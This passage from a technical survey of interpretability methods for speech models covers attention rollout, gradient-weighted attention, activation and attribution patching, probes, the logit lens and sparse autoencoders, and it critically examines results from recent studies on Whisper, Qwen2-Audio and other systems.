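The contrastive maps also give some idea of what overrides the default. In the flipped examples from the earlier transformer, "I" was the highest-scoring English word in 36% to 46% of cases, depending on the language, compared with 25% to 33% over all examples. "I" has no gender in English, but a network can use the sound of the voice saying it. Conti and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses "I" to connect "curious" with the speaker, much as a text translator uses "he" or "she".

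The highest scores were between 350 and 2,500 Hz, the range of the first two formants, rather than between 80 and 350 Hz, where F0 lies. The peaks were also at higher frequencies for feminine forms, as women's formants generally are. This suggests that the network relies more on formants than on pitch, which would answer, for this network, the question AudioMNIST left open. But the evidence isn't conclusive, because the harmonics of F0 run through the formant range, so masking that range also removes information about pitch. In addition, 99.9% of the successful deletions removed something between 80 and 350 Hz.

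Newer speech models may not use the voice in this way. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, had male and female synthetic voices read passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics, and asked five speech-to-speech models to name the speaker's gender. The topic influenced the answers of all five. The worst model was wrong 2% of the time when the stereotype matched the voice and 90% of the time when the two clashed, so it relied mostly on the topic.

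## Using attention weights to locate the evidence in transformers

SPES runs a network on 20,000 masked copies of a recording to produce the saliency maps for one transcript. Attention weights look like a faster alternative, because a transformer already computes them whenever it runs. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, a speech recogniser took about two and a half minutes to transcribe a test set and record its attention weights, while producing the saliency maps took about 27 hours.

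### What an attention weight is

For each time step, an attention head computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update step i, it compares the query of i with the key of every step j and turns the results into weights:

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. If the scaled comparisons with three steps are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights always add up to 1. The head's output for step i is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, Σ_j a_ij · v_j.

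A large weight therefore doesn't guarantee a large contribution. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a silent frame and 0.2 to a frame of the [s] in "stop", and their values are the single numbers 0.1 and 2. The silent frame contributes 0.08 and the [s] contributes 0.4, which is five times as much with a quarter of the weight. Many transformers put a lot of attention on an early position, known as an attention sink, that carries no information about the input.

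Each block also mixes information between time steps, as with the audio tokens in Allouche and Keshet's study. A large weight in a later block therefore doesn't show when the evidence occurred. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) compared attention weights with leave-one-out scores in a six-layer text model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the five layers above it.

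### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout, which follows the weights back through the layers to the input. Each block adds the output of attention to the vector it already had, so they average the layer's attention matrix W with the identity matrix I, which represents each step keeping its own vector. They then multiply the matrices of all L layers:

A = 0.5 · W + 0.5 · I

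R = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

Row i of R contains the share of each input step in the final vector at step i.

For example, take three frames of "stop": the [s], the vowel and the final closure. In the first layer, the vowel frame puts all its attention on the [s], and the other two frames attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the closure frame puts all its attention on the vowel, and the others attend to themselves. The rows of the matrices are then:

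| Frame | A₁ | A₂ | R = A₂ · A₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: [s] | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2: vowel | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 3: closure | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) |

The closure frame never attends directly to the [s], but a quarter of its attention rollout falls on it, because the closure frame attends to the vowel frame, which already contains information from the [s].

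In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with leave-one-out from 0.29 to 0.71. But in a larger model that classified sentences by sentiment, neither raw attention nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 with the input gradients. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout relies on many simplifying assumptions.

One of these is that all value vectors matter equally, so the silent frame with a weight of 0.8 would still dominate. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list other parts of a transformer that rollout leaves out, including normalisation and the small networks that process each vector after attention. They also show that multiplying many attention matrices tends to make the rows of the result alike. They measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between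 any two rows. In the example above, it is 1 for each layer alone and 0.75 for R. When it is close to 0, the rows are almost identical, so rollout gives nearly the same explanation for every position. In transformers trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements, the coefficient fell with depth. A deep speech encoder may behave differently, but the coefficient would be worth computing before interpreting its rollout.

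### Weighting attention by the gradient

Rollout also gives the same map for every class, because its calculation doesn't use the class score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out the same limitation for images. If a network classifies "stop" as "up", rollout can't separate the evidence for the two words.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed this in 2021 by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen class score with respect to that weight. Starting with R = I, their method updates R at each layer:

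R ← R + Ā · R, where Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the plus sign means replacing negative products with zero.

Suppose that, for the score of "stop", the gradient is 0.8 for the weight from the vowel frame to the [s], 0.5 for the weight from the closure to the vowel, and zero for all other weights. After the first layer, the vowel's row is (0.8, 1, 0). After the second, the closure's row is (0, 0, 1) + 0.5 · (0.8, 1, 0) = (0.4, 0.5, 1). For "up", attention to the [s] should lower the score, so the first gradient is negative and the method replaces the product of gradient and weight with zero. If the second gradient is still 0.5, the closure's row becomes (0, 0.5, 1), so the [s] now counts towards "stop" but not "up".

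Gradients also help with frames that receive much attention but contribute little to the output. A head's output is Σ_j a_ij · v_j, so the gradient for an attention weight depends on the value vector it multiplies. If the class score were the output in the earlier example, the gradients would be 0.1 for the silent frame and 2 for the [s]. Multiplying them by the attention weights gives 0.08 and 0.4, the exact contributions. However, the method discards evidence against an answer, and a gradient can be zero even for sound that the decision depends on.

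### Attention between text and sound

In a recogniser such as Whisper, the decoder accesses the encoder's output through cross-attention, which gives each token a set of weights over the encoded frames. Developers already use these weights to estimate when each word occurred. Papi, Fucci and colleagues tested whether the weights also explain the choice of token by comparing them with SPES maps for three speech transcription models, two of which also translate speech.

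For an English recogniser with 125 million parameters, the best single attention head had a correlation of 0.52 with the SPES maps. Averaging the heads of the last layer raised this to 0.59. Across the two larger models, the best correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.63, depending on the task and language. When the researchers masked the encoder's output instead of the spectrogram, which removes the effect of mixing inside the encoder, the best correlations rose to between 0.52 and 0.75. Mixing therefore explains only part of the mismatch.

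The researchers interpret these correlations as the share of relevance that cross-attention captures, hence the "half" in their title. This interpretation is generous, because two maps with a correlation of 0.6 share only 36% of their variance. SPES maps are also explanations and can be wrong.

A deletion test on the English recogniser compares cross-attention with SPES more directly. The full SPES maps scored 91.3, where higher is better. Keeping only the timing of the SPES scores and discarding the frequencies lowered the result to 52.9, while cross-attention scored 41.2. Most of the gap therefore comes from cross-attention's lack of frequency information, which no choice of heads can restore.

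### LEAF-X

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, combine several of these ideas in a method for speech recognisers called LEAF-X. For each token, it first gives more weight to heads whose attention is concentrated on a few frames. It measures concentration by entropy, which is high when attention is spread evenly:

H = −Σ_t a_t · log a_t

w = (1 − H / log T)^(1/τ)

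T is the number of frames, and τ controls how strongly the method favours concentrated heads. With four frames and τ = 1, a head with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 gets w = 0.88, and a head that spreads its attention evenly gets w = 0.

But a head fixed on an uninformative frame also has concentrated attention. LEAF-X can correct for this by multiplying each attention weight by the absolute gradient of the token's log-probability. It then combines the layers by rollout. An optional last step weights each layer by how much the token's loss rises when that layer's cross-attention is switched off. If the loss rises by 0.3 for one layer and 0.1 for another, and falls for a third, the layers get weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. This step needs up to one extra run per layer for every token, and it is a cruder intervention than activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another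 input.

The researchers tested LEAF-X on Whisper-large-v3 with audiobook recordings. They compared it with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, masking stretches of time, raw attention and two methods that combine attention with other signals. SaCo weights a rollout by gradients, and Transformer Attribution passes relevance back through the attention layers. Localisation is the overlap between the top-ranked frames and the word's position in the recording. Stability is how similar the explanations are before and after a slight change to the audio, such as mild noise. Infidelity is how badly the scores predict the effect of random changes.

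| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) | Stability (higher is better) | Concentration (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| SaCo | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
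| Masking stretches | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| SHAP | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

SaCo was slightly better at localisation. On Canary-Qwen, which connects a speech encoder to a language model, SaCo and LEAF-X tied at 0.70 for localisation on recorded talks, and LEAF-X led on the other four measures.

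LEAF-X's lead over SaCo is less certain than it appears in the table. Their deletion scores differ by 0.06, but Ranjan and colleagues estimate that these scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07. Their stability scores also differ by 0.06 but vary by only 0.01 to 0.03, so that difference is more certain. The researchers don't rely on the concentration score because LEAF-X favours concentrated attention by design. They did not compare LEAF-X with SPES, which would have been the most informative comparison.

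The researchers also rescaled every measure to a range from 0 to 1, in the same way for all methods. This preserves the order of the methods but makes ratios hard to interpret. The 32% improvement in faithfulness they report depends on where the rescaling put zero.

Removing entropy weighting hurt LEAF-X most, raising its deletion score (lower is better) from 0.45 to 0.57, about the same as the score for raw attention. Removing rollout raised it to 0.54, removing the gradients to 0.50, and removing the layer test to only 0.48. The layer test seems hardly worth including for most uses.

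LEAF-X also assigns each encoder frame's score to the moment in the recording that the frame represents, so it can still put the evidence in the wrong place when the encoder mixes information across frames. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that reviewers of medical or emergency transcripts could use the maps to check important words. They did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether the maps would help people find errors.

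### Detecting fake speech

*What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, by Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, applies gradient-weighted relevance to a detector that consists of wav2vec 2.0 and a classifier called AASIST. Chefer and colleagues' method reads the explanation from the row of R for a special position that feeds the classifier. This detector has no such position, so the researchers subtract the identity matrix from R and average all its rows:

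r = Σ_t W_t · R_t / Σ_t W_t

The weight W_t is the size of the gradient of the class score with respect to row t of the last attention matrix. The method then stretches r to the length of the waveform so that each sample gets a score, but the true resolution is about 20 milliseconds, the spacing of wav2vec 2.0's vectors.

They compared this method, named GATR, with Grad-CAM and two approximations of SHAP. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of a convolutional layer by its average gradient and adds up the results. They used two datasets. ASVspoof 2019 resembles the detector's training data, and the detector's error rate on it was 0.2%. In-the-Wild has more realistic recordings and newer fakes, and the error rate on it was 10.8%. The researchers replaced between 10% and 90% of each recording with noise, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked parts. The table gives the area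 under the error-rate curve.

| Method | ASVspoof: highest first (higher is better) | ASVspoof: lowest first (lower is better) | In-the-Wild: highest first (higher is better) | In-the-Wild: lowest first (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 25.75 | 12.74 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 42.41 | 18.16 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 39.80 | 23.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 32.78 | 26.48 |

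GATR was clearly best at finding parts the detector did not need. But noise in its highest-ranked parts did less damage than noise in GradientSHAP's, and on In-the-Wild it did the least damage of the four methods. This may be partly because GradientSHAP's more detailed maps can scatter noise over single samples throughout the waveform, while GATR's smooth maps produce longer stretches of noise.

The researchers also used recordings in which only some stretches were fake. GradientSHAP gave more relevance to the genuine stretches, even though the detector was judging whether the recordings were fake. The other three methods gave more relevance to the fake stretches. GATR did best on most measures, though not all, so it was a reasonable choice for the researchers' analysis of the detector.

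That analysis contradicted some conclusions from smaller studies. An earlier team had examined 100 recordings for each type of fake and suggested that the telltale flaws may lie in vowels. Grinberg and colleagues averaged GATR's scores over whole datasets. For each category of sound, they calculated how far its average score, S_c, differed from the average over all sounds, S:

RCQ = 100 · (S_c − S) / S

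If the average score is 0.3 for vowels and 0.2 overall, the RCQ for vowels is 50. For ASVspoof fakes, unstressed vowels ranked highest among the speech sounds, but consonants came second. For In-the-Wild fakes, all types of vowel scored about the same, and consonants scored lowest. Compared with louder speech and non-speech, quiet speech, which includes the beginnings and ends of utterances, was the most important for ASVspoof fakes and the least important for In-the-Wild fakes.

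One reason for the differences is that a small sample may not represent its dataset. The datasets also contain different fakes and recording conditions, so results from even a large sample of one may not apply to the other. The results also depend on the explanation method. For one genuine recording, DeepSHAP mainly highlighted the gaps between speech, while GradientSHAP highlighted the speech. The two methods still disagreed when the researchers averaged over the whole dataset, so a larger sample does not remove a method's bias.

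### "Attention maps" without attention weights

Some researchers use "attention map" to mean any picture of the input regions that influenced a decision. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (Xu, Plumbley and Wang, 2026) evaluates such maps for a convolutional network, which has no attention weights in the sense used here. It compares Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map by its average gradient, with LayerCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

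Their version of the deletion test masks only values that score at least 0.2 on the map, because the order of the near-zero values is close to random. It also gives higher scores to early falls in accuracy by dividing each fall by the share of the input already masked. A fall of ten percentage points counts as 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 when 2% of the input is masked, but only 0.5 when 20% is. LayerCAM scored 15.5 on the first group of layers and 9.5 on the last, while Grad-CAM scored about 10 on both.

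The researchers then joined one second of speech from each of two speakers. With the last group of layers, 76% of Grad-CAM's map fell on the first speaker's half when explaining that speaker's score, and 20% when explaining the other speaker's. For LayerCAM with the first group, which had the best deletion score, the figures were 52% and 46%, so its maps hardly distinguished the speakers. This is only one example, but it shows that a map can score well on deletion without explaining the choice between two answers. Xu and colleagues suspect that the deletion test favours detailed maps, because these follow the formants closely, while some of the masking from coarse maps falls on silence.

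### Finding the seconds behind an answer

Language models that accept sound produce long answers, and masking the audio separately for each sentence takes many runs. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the attention on each second of audio while the model writes a sentence, averaging over all heads in the last third of the layers. The sum matters because a second of sound or video occupies many positions, none of which may have a large weight. In tests on video, counting only the position with the largest weight located the evidence no better than chance.

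The researchers tested the rankings by replacing the top-ranked seconds with silence, rerunning the model with its original answer held fixed, and comparing the fall in log-probability with the fall from hiding random seconds. They fed the silence into the audio encoder, so the test measures the effect of the sound itself. On audio questions in Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding the 20% of the recording that OmniTrace ranked highest lowered the log-probability per token by 0.077 more than hiding random seconds did. Using the leave-one-out ranking, which needed 17 extra runs per question, the difference was 0.100. OmniTrace achieved 77% of leave-one-out's effect on audio without any extra runs, 96% on video, and 95% on documents with images.

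This test favors leave-one-out because both hide sound in the same way. But leave-one-out can miss redundant evidence, so a method that achieves 77% of its effect has not necessarily found 77% of the evidence.

OmniTrace worked less evenly on another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, where it reached 72% of leave-one-out's effect on audio but only 23% on documents. The researchers then used masked examples to train a separate weight for each attention head. This raised the figures to 89% on audio and 96% on documents, so the attention contained most of the evidence. About four-fifths of the trained weight lay outside the last third of the layers, which shows that the default setting had used the wrong layers.

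Asking Qwen2.5-Omni to cite its evidence worked much worse. It gave a valid time span in only 38% of its audio answers, and 32 of the 120 answers with a time span repeated the example in the instructions. Where it did cite audio, hiding the seconds chosen by OmniTrace had 3.1 times the effect of hiding the same number of seconds cited by the model.

### Heads that track a speaker

Training head weights helps, but it leaves open which heads to use. Das (2026) studied this in *Inherited Heads* with recordings of six people speaking in turn. Three audio-language models had to describe what one of the speakers talked about. They described the right speaker in 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing.

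Das ranked the heads in two ways. Attention mass is the share of a head's attention on the requested speaker's segment. Selectivity is that share divided by the head's total attention to all six segments. A head that puts 0.30 on the right segment and 0.60 on the other five has a mass of 0.30 and a selectivity of 0.33. A head that puts 0.05 on the right segment and 0.01 on the other five has a mass of 0.05 and a selectivity of 0.83. The first head has the higher mass because it attends more to the audio overall, but the second puts most of its audio attention on the speaker the question asks about.

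To test the rankings, Das took the top 100 heads from each and forced their attention onto a chosen speaker.

| Model | Heads in both top 100s | Chosen speaker described: selectivity | Chosen speaker described: mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Audio | 69 | 98.3% | 64.7% |
| SALMONN | 37 | 90.7% | 80.7% |
| Ultravox | 4 | 99.0% | 1.7% |

The selective heads did better in all three models, but the extreme result for Ultravox may be due more to the heads' layers than to their ranking. Its high-mass heads were in much earlier layers, on average layer 6 rather than 23, and Das did not test random heads at that depth. Das also ran the models with their numbers rounded to four bits, which could have changed the rankings.

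Much of this ability to follow a speaker seems to come from the language models inside these systems. Das ranked the attention heads of text-only models by their selectivity on a written version of the task, then used the heads at the same positions in the audio models. These heads steered the description to the chosen speaker in 81% to 95% of trials.

Weighting attention by the size of the vectors each head passes on raised the success of Ultravox's high-mass heads from 1.7% to at most 20.3%. Large weights on vectors that contribute little therefore explain only a small part of these heads' failure. The steering results show what the selective heads can make a model do, but not what they normally do. At a strength where steering worked almost perfectly in Ultravox, only 17% of the attention the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers. The rest came from the written prompt and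 the attention sink.

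## Intervening on components inside the network

Das forced selected attention heads to attend to one speaker, which shows what those heads can make a model do. To find which components contributed to an answer the model gave on its own, we can change a component's activation and measure how much the answer changes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the component can be a whole layer, an attention head or a single neuron.

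The simplest change is ablation, which sets the component's activation to zero and reruns the network. If the class score falls, the component contributed to it. But the activation may never be zero on real recordings, which raises the same doubt as masking part of a recording with silence.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses a replacement that the network has actually produced, for a different recording. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure as three runs. The first run processes a "clean" recording and stores its activations. The second processes a "corrupted" recording, which is similar but leads to another answer. The third repeats the second, with one activation copied in from the first. If m is the score we are tracking, the share of the difference that the copied activation restores is

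P = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

We can also copy in the opposite direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) copies activations in both directions in networks that decode speech from brain signals. Copying an activation from the better-performing run into the worse one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore performance. Copying from the worse run into the better one tests whether the activation being replaced was necessary.

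Suppose the clean recording is of the word "stop". In the corrupted copy, faint room noise replaces the [s], and the network outputs "up". We track the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "up", which has invented values here of 3 for the clean recording and −1 for the corrupted one.

| Component | Score after copying clean into corrupted | Share restored | Score after copying corrupted into clean | Share lost |
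| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A | 2 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Filter B | 2 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 0.10 |
| Filter C | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Filter D | 2.8 | 0.95 | −0.8 | 0.95 |

Filters A and B both detect the hiss, and either is nearly enough on its own. Each therefore restores most of the difference, but losing just one has little effect on the network. Filter D, in a later layer, combines their outputs, and the network depends on it. Copying in only one direction would give a badly misleading picture of A and B.

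Filter C responds to the vowel, which is the same in both recordings, so copying its activation changes nothing. The network may still need the vowel to recognise "stop". Patching explains the difference between two recordings, much as Integrated Gradients explains the difference from a baseline, so it can't detect evidence that the two recordings share.

The recordings also have to line up in time. If one speaker's [s] falls where another speaker's vowel is, copying the activation at that time step mixes up two different sounds. Editing a single recording avoids this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that even with well-matched recordings, the copied activation and its new surroundings may form a combination the network never produces by itself.

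### Attribution patching

Every patch takes another run of the network, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. The largest Whisper model has 640 cross-attention heads in its decoder, so testing them one at a time takes 640 runs for each pair of recordings. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one run per recording and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

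Suppose filter A has an activation of 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the gradient in the corrupted run is 1.6. The estimated effect is 3.2, close to the true rise of 3 in the table. But the saturation problem also applies here. If a later unit blocks small signals from filter A, the gradient and the estimate are both 0, even though copying the full activation would have a large effect.

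In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) reduce the problem as Integrated Gradients does, by averaging the gradient over five steps between the corrupted input and the clean one. A gradient-based ranking can put components in the wrong order, so they check theirs by keeping the top-ranked components, replacing all the others with their activations from the corrupted run, and measuring how much of the original behaviour remains.

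### What a layer contains and what the answer uses

A probe, like those that Fucci and colleagues trained on translation networks, shows that a property is readable from a layer's activations. Unlike patching, it does not show whether the network uses that property.

*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. Its 3,594 test items are drawn from acted English speech, and many pair a recording with a false written claim about the voice. For example, the prompt says the speaker is an adult male, but the voice is a woman's, and the model has to name the speaker's gender. The prompt even warns that the description may not match the audio. The other items concern emotion and sarcasm.

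They tested six audio-language models and chose Qwen2-Audio for closer study because it followed the text most strongly. Given only the audio, it named the speaker's gender correctly 98.7% of the time. When the text contradicted the voice, it followed the text in 94.9% of cases.

Banerjee and colleagues used a probe to recover the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy from layer 13 of the audio encoder onwards, and the information was still present when the encoder's output reached the language model. They tested the probe on speakers it had not been trained on, so it had not simply memorised voices. Attribution patching, however, showed that the model answered mainly from the text, which contributed 3.29 to the answer, compared with 0.18 for the audio.

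The perfect probe score is partly due to the recordings, which were acted speech. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) probed the encoder that Whisper and Qwen2-Audio share, using audiobooks, and reached at most 94.6%. The ratio of 18 to 1 is also only an estimate, because it rests on a gradient approximation. The top-ranked 20% of components reproduced all of the model's behaviour, which supports the ranking as a whole but doesn't check the ratio. In a large model, 20% of the components is also far too much for a person to read as an explanation.

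To find out how the false claim reached the answer, Banerjee and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops chosen positions from attending to others. Stopping only the answer position from attending to the claim raised accuracy on gender from 6.7% to only 8.3%, but stopping every position after the claim from attending to it raised accuracy to 71.7%. Information from the claim had evidently reached the answer through the words of the question and the answer options. The broader knockout also lowered accuracy on a control test from 100% to 80%.

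A narrower version, which blocked only the middle layers while the model wrote a free answer, worked better. The model named the false gender in 43% of its answers instead of all of them, and its accuracy on items where text and voice agreed did not fall. The sample was small, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. The rise to 71.7% came from a multiple-choice test, even though Banerjee and colleagues conclude that such tests miss this effect. Their results do show that blocking the answer position alone is not enough.

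All of this comes from one model, and the probe covered gender but not emotion, though evidence from other models is consistent with it. Cho and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox a spoken sentence and a written one that contradicted it, such as "Closed stations are shown in normal font" and "Open stations are shown in normal font". They then replaced the activations of the components that mattered most for text. This raised the share of cases in which Qwen2-Audio followed the audio from 33–44% to 67–85%, depending on the type of contradiction, and raised Ultravox's share from 18–37% to 81–95%.

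The information from the audio must therefore have survived. Cho and colleagues also argue that the text components actively suppress it, but the ablation result can be explained without suppression. If text and audio each added evidence for their own answer, and the text added more, removing the text would also let the audio determine the answer.

Cho and colleagues also tried to strengthen the audio's influence by copying its activations from late layers back into earlier ones, which raised the share of answers that followed the audio from 35% to 46%. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated this on 300 items with different synthetic voices, they found no measurable change (20.7% to 21.3%). They suspect the method depends heavily on its exact settings.

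Heads that attend to the audio may be a better place to intervene. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) chose heads whose attention mass on the audio correlated with correct answers. Amplifying the audio's effect, as found in those heads' layers, raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on a general audio test from 49% to 57%.

Models can also fail to use information they contain when nothing contradicts the audio. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) joined two recordings from Speech Commands and asked models which words occurred and in what order. Audio Flamingo Next identified single words 97% of the time but answered only 44% of the questions about pairs correctly. A probe could still read both words from the model's internal vectors with about 81% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also used attention knockout, but only on questions the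 models normally answered correctly, so it shows which routes support correct answers but not where errors arise. They add that cutting one attention link increases the remaining weights, so the effect of a knockout isn't due only to the loss of that link.

### Invented and repeated words

Speech recognisers sometimes output words that nobody said, or repeat a phrase hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues looked for the causes in the large version of Whisper and in Qwen2-Audio, partly by using two methods that decode intermediate layers into text.

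The logit lens takes the decoder's vector at some layer, r, and multiplies it by the matrix E that normally turns the last layer's vector into logits:

z = E · r

The result shows which token the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Across 600 recordings in six languages, the probability of each model's final token stayed low until about layer 20 of 32 and then rose sharply. A low probability doesn't prove that a layer lacks information about the token, since earlier layers may store it in a form that E can't decode. In Whisper's first layer, the lens gives the top token a probability of 1, but this falls over the next few layers, so even a probability that high is very unlikely to reflect a settled prediction there.

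The encoder lens skips the upper layers of the encoder and passes an earlier layer's output straight to the decoder. From about the first 22 layers of Whisper, the decoder produced mostly nothing or stray punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes produced fluent sentences that began correctly but then diverged from the recording. One speaker said "Yes, I need repose", and the output from layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom". From layer 27 to layer 30, many outputs were repetitive, and only the last two layers gave clean transcripts. With Qwen2-Audio, the lens produced the phrase "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever the language. Glazer and colleagues think the phrase comes from a dataset of emotional speech that the model memorised.

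These outputs resemble the errors the models make in normal use, but the resemblance may be superficial. The decoder was trained only on the output of the last encoder layer. Any other input is a large disturbance, and the decoder may simply produce invented sentences when it can't interpret its input.

Patching gives more direct evidence. Glazer and colleagues made 700 synthetic sentences in which an unlikely word sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener expects "white rice". In 153 of these, Whisper transcribed the expected word instead of the spoken one. The researchers then replaced the activations of individual components with those recorded while the model processed white noise.

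| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences with the expected word instead of the spoken one | 153 of 700 | 251 of 700 |
| Errors corrected by patching | 136 (89%) | 176 (70%) |
| Corrected by patching the encoder | 130 (85%) | 171 (68%) |
| Corrected by patching the decoder | 126 (82%) | 147 (59%) |

Glazer and colleagues conclude from the benefit of noise in the encoder that the encoder uses context as well as sound. The benefit is surprising because researchers usually assume that the encoder handles sound and the decoder handles expectations about words. Their probe results are consistent with this conclusion. In the last encoder layer, the probes distinguished words from different categories, such as fruits and clothing, with 86% accuracy on average.

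But the percentages probably overstate the components' role in these errors. The researchers tried many components on each error, and with two similar words competing, almost any disturbance might switch the output to the other word. Running the same patches on sentences that Whisper transcribed correctly would show how often disturbance alone turns a right word into a wrong one.

The result on repetition is more specific. The researchers collected 102 recordings in Japanese and English that made Whisper repeat itself, and patched in activations from ordinary recordings or set activations to zero. Changing the cross-attention in decoder layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Changing just one head in layer 18 stopped it in 78%. Equally large changes to the decoder's self-attention and feed-forward parts had no measurable effect, so general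 disturbance is an unlikely explanation. The result also makes sense, because the decoder uses cross-attention to keep its place in the recording.

Probes have also been used to study invented words. Whisper sometimes produces coherent sentences for recordings that contain no speech. In decoder layers 10 to 28, a probe separated these recordings from real speech without error, so the decoder produced sentences even though it contained the information that there was no speech. Another probe identified Whisper's worst transcripts of audiobooks with 93% accuracy. It could be useful as a warning signal, but a transcript with many errors isn't necessarily invented, and neither probe shows what caused the errors.

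### Sparse autoencoders

Patching a whole layer copies everything the layer contains. Patching a single neuron is more precise, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated sounds. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so it represents each property as a direction (a pattern across many neurons) instead of with a separate neuron. In "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata (October 2026) argues that single neurons are mostly understandable. He estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, but none of these speech studies tests the claim. The closest evidence for speech is a 2023 blog post by Reid, which Glazer and colleagues cite for the finding that neurons in Whisper's encoder match phoneme patterns.

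A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns these directions from a layer's activations. It turns the layer's vector h into a much longer list of features, z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

The function σ keeps only the largest values, and training makes the rebuilt vector ĥ as close to h as possible. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 1) for hiss, (1, −1) for voicing and (0, 1) for loudness. It could describe the vector (3, 1) as 2 units of hiss, 1 unit of voicing and no loudness, because 2 · (1, 1) + 1 · (1, −1) = (3, 1). The first neuron's value of 3 combines hiss and voicing, which the autoencoder represents as separate features.

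In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on all 12 encoder layers of the small version of Whisper and of HuBERT, which learns from unlabelled speech much as wav2vec 2.0 does. They used about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder turns 768 numbers per time step into 6,144 features, about 50 of which are active at once. Some features responded to laughter, sighs or whispering, and two in HuBERT marked the beginning and end of speech.

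They also labelled features with phonemes and report that the labels identify the phoneme in 92% of Whisper's time steps and 89% of HuBERT's. The test is lenient because a time step counts as correct if any active feature has the right label, and dozens may be active.

If a second autoencoder trained from a different random start found different features, it would be hard to believe that the first had found the network's real building blocks. Aparin and colleagues count two features as the same if they overlap in more than half the time steps where either is active, and they report that over 50% of features are stable. Their detailed results for HuBERT, given here as shares of all 6,144 features, are less uniform.

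| Recordings used for the comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Sound events | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

On speech, only layers 10 and 12 exceed 50%. The figures may be somewhat too low, because features that never respond to the sample can't be matched. Even so, layer 1's 7% is a poor basis for explanations. For Whisper, the researchers compared an autoencoder only with an earlier stage of its own training, a much easier test, so the stability of Whisper's features remains unknown.

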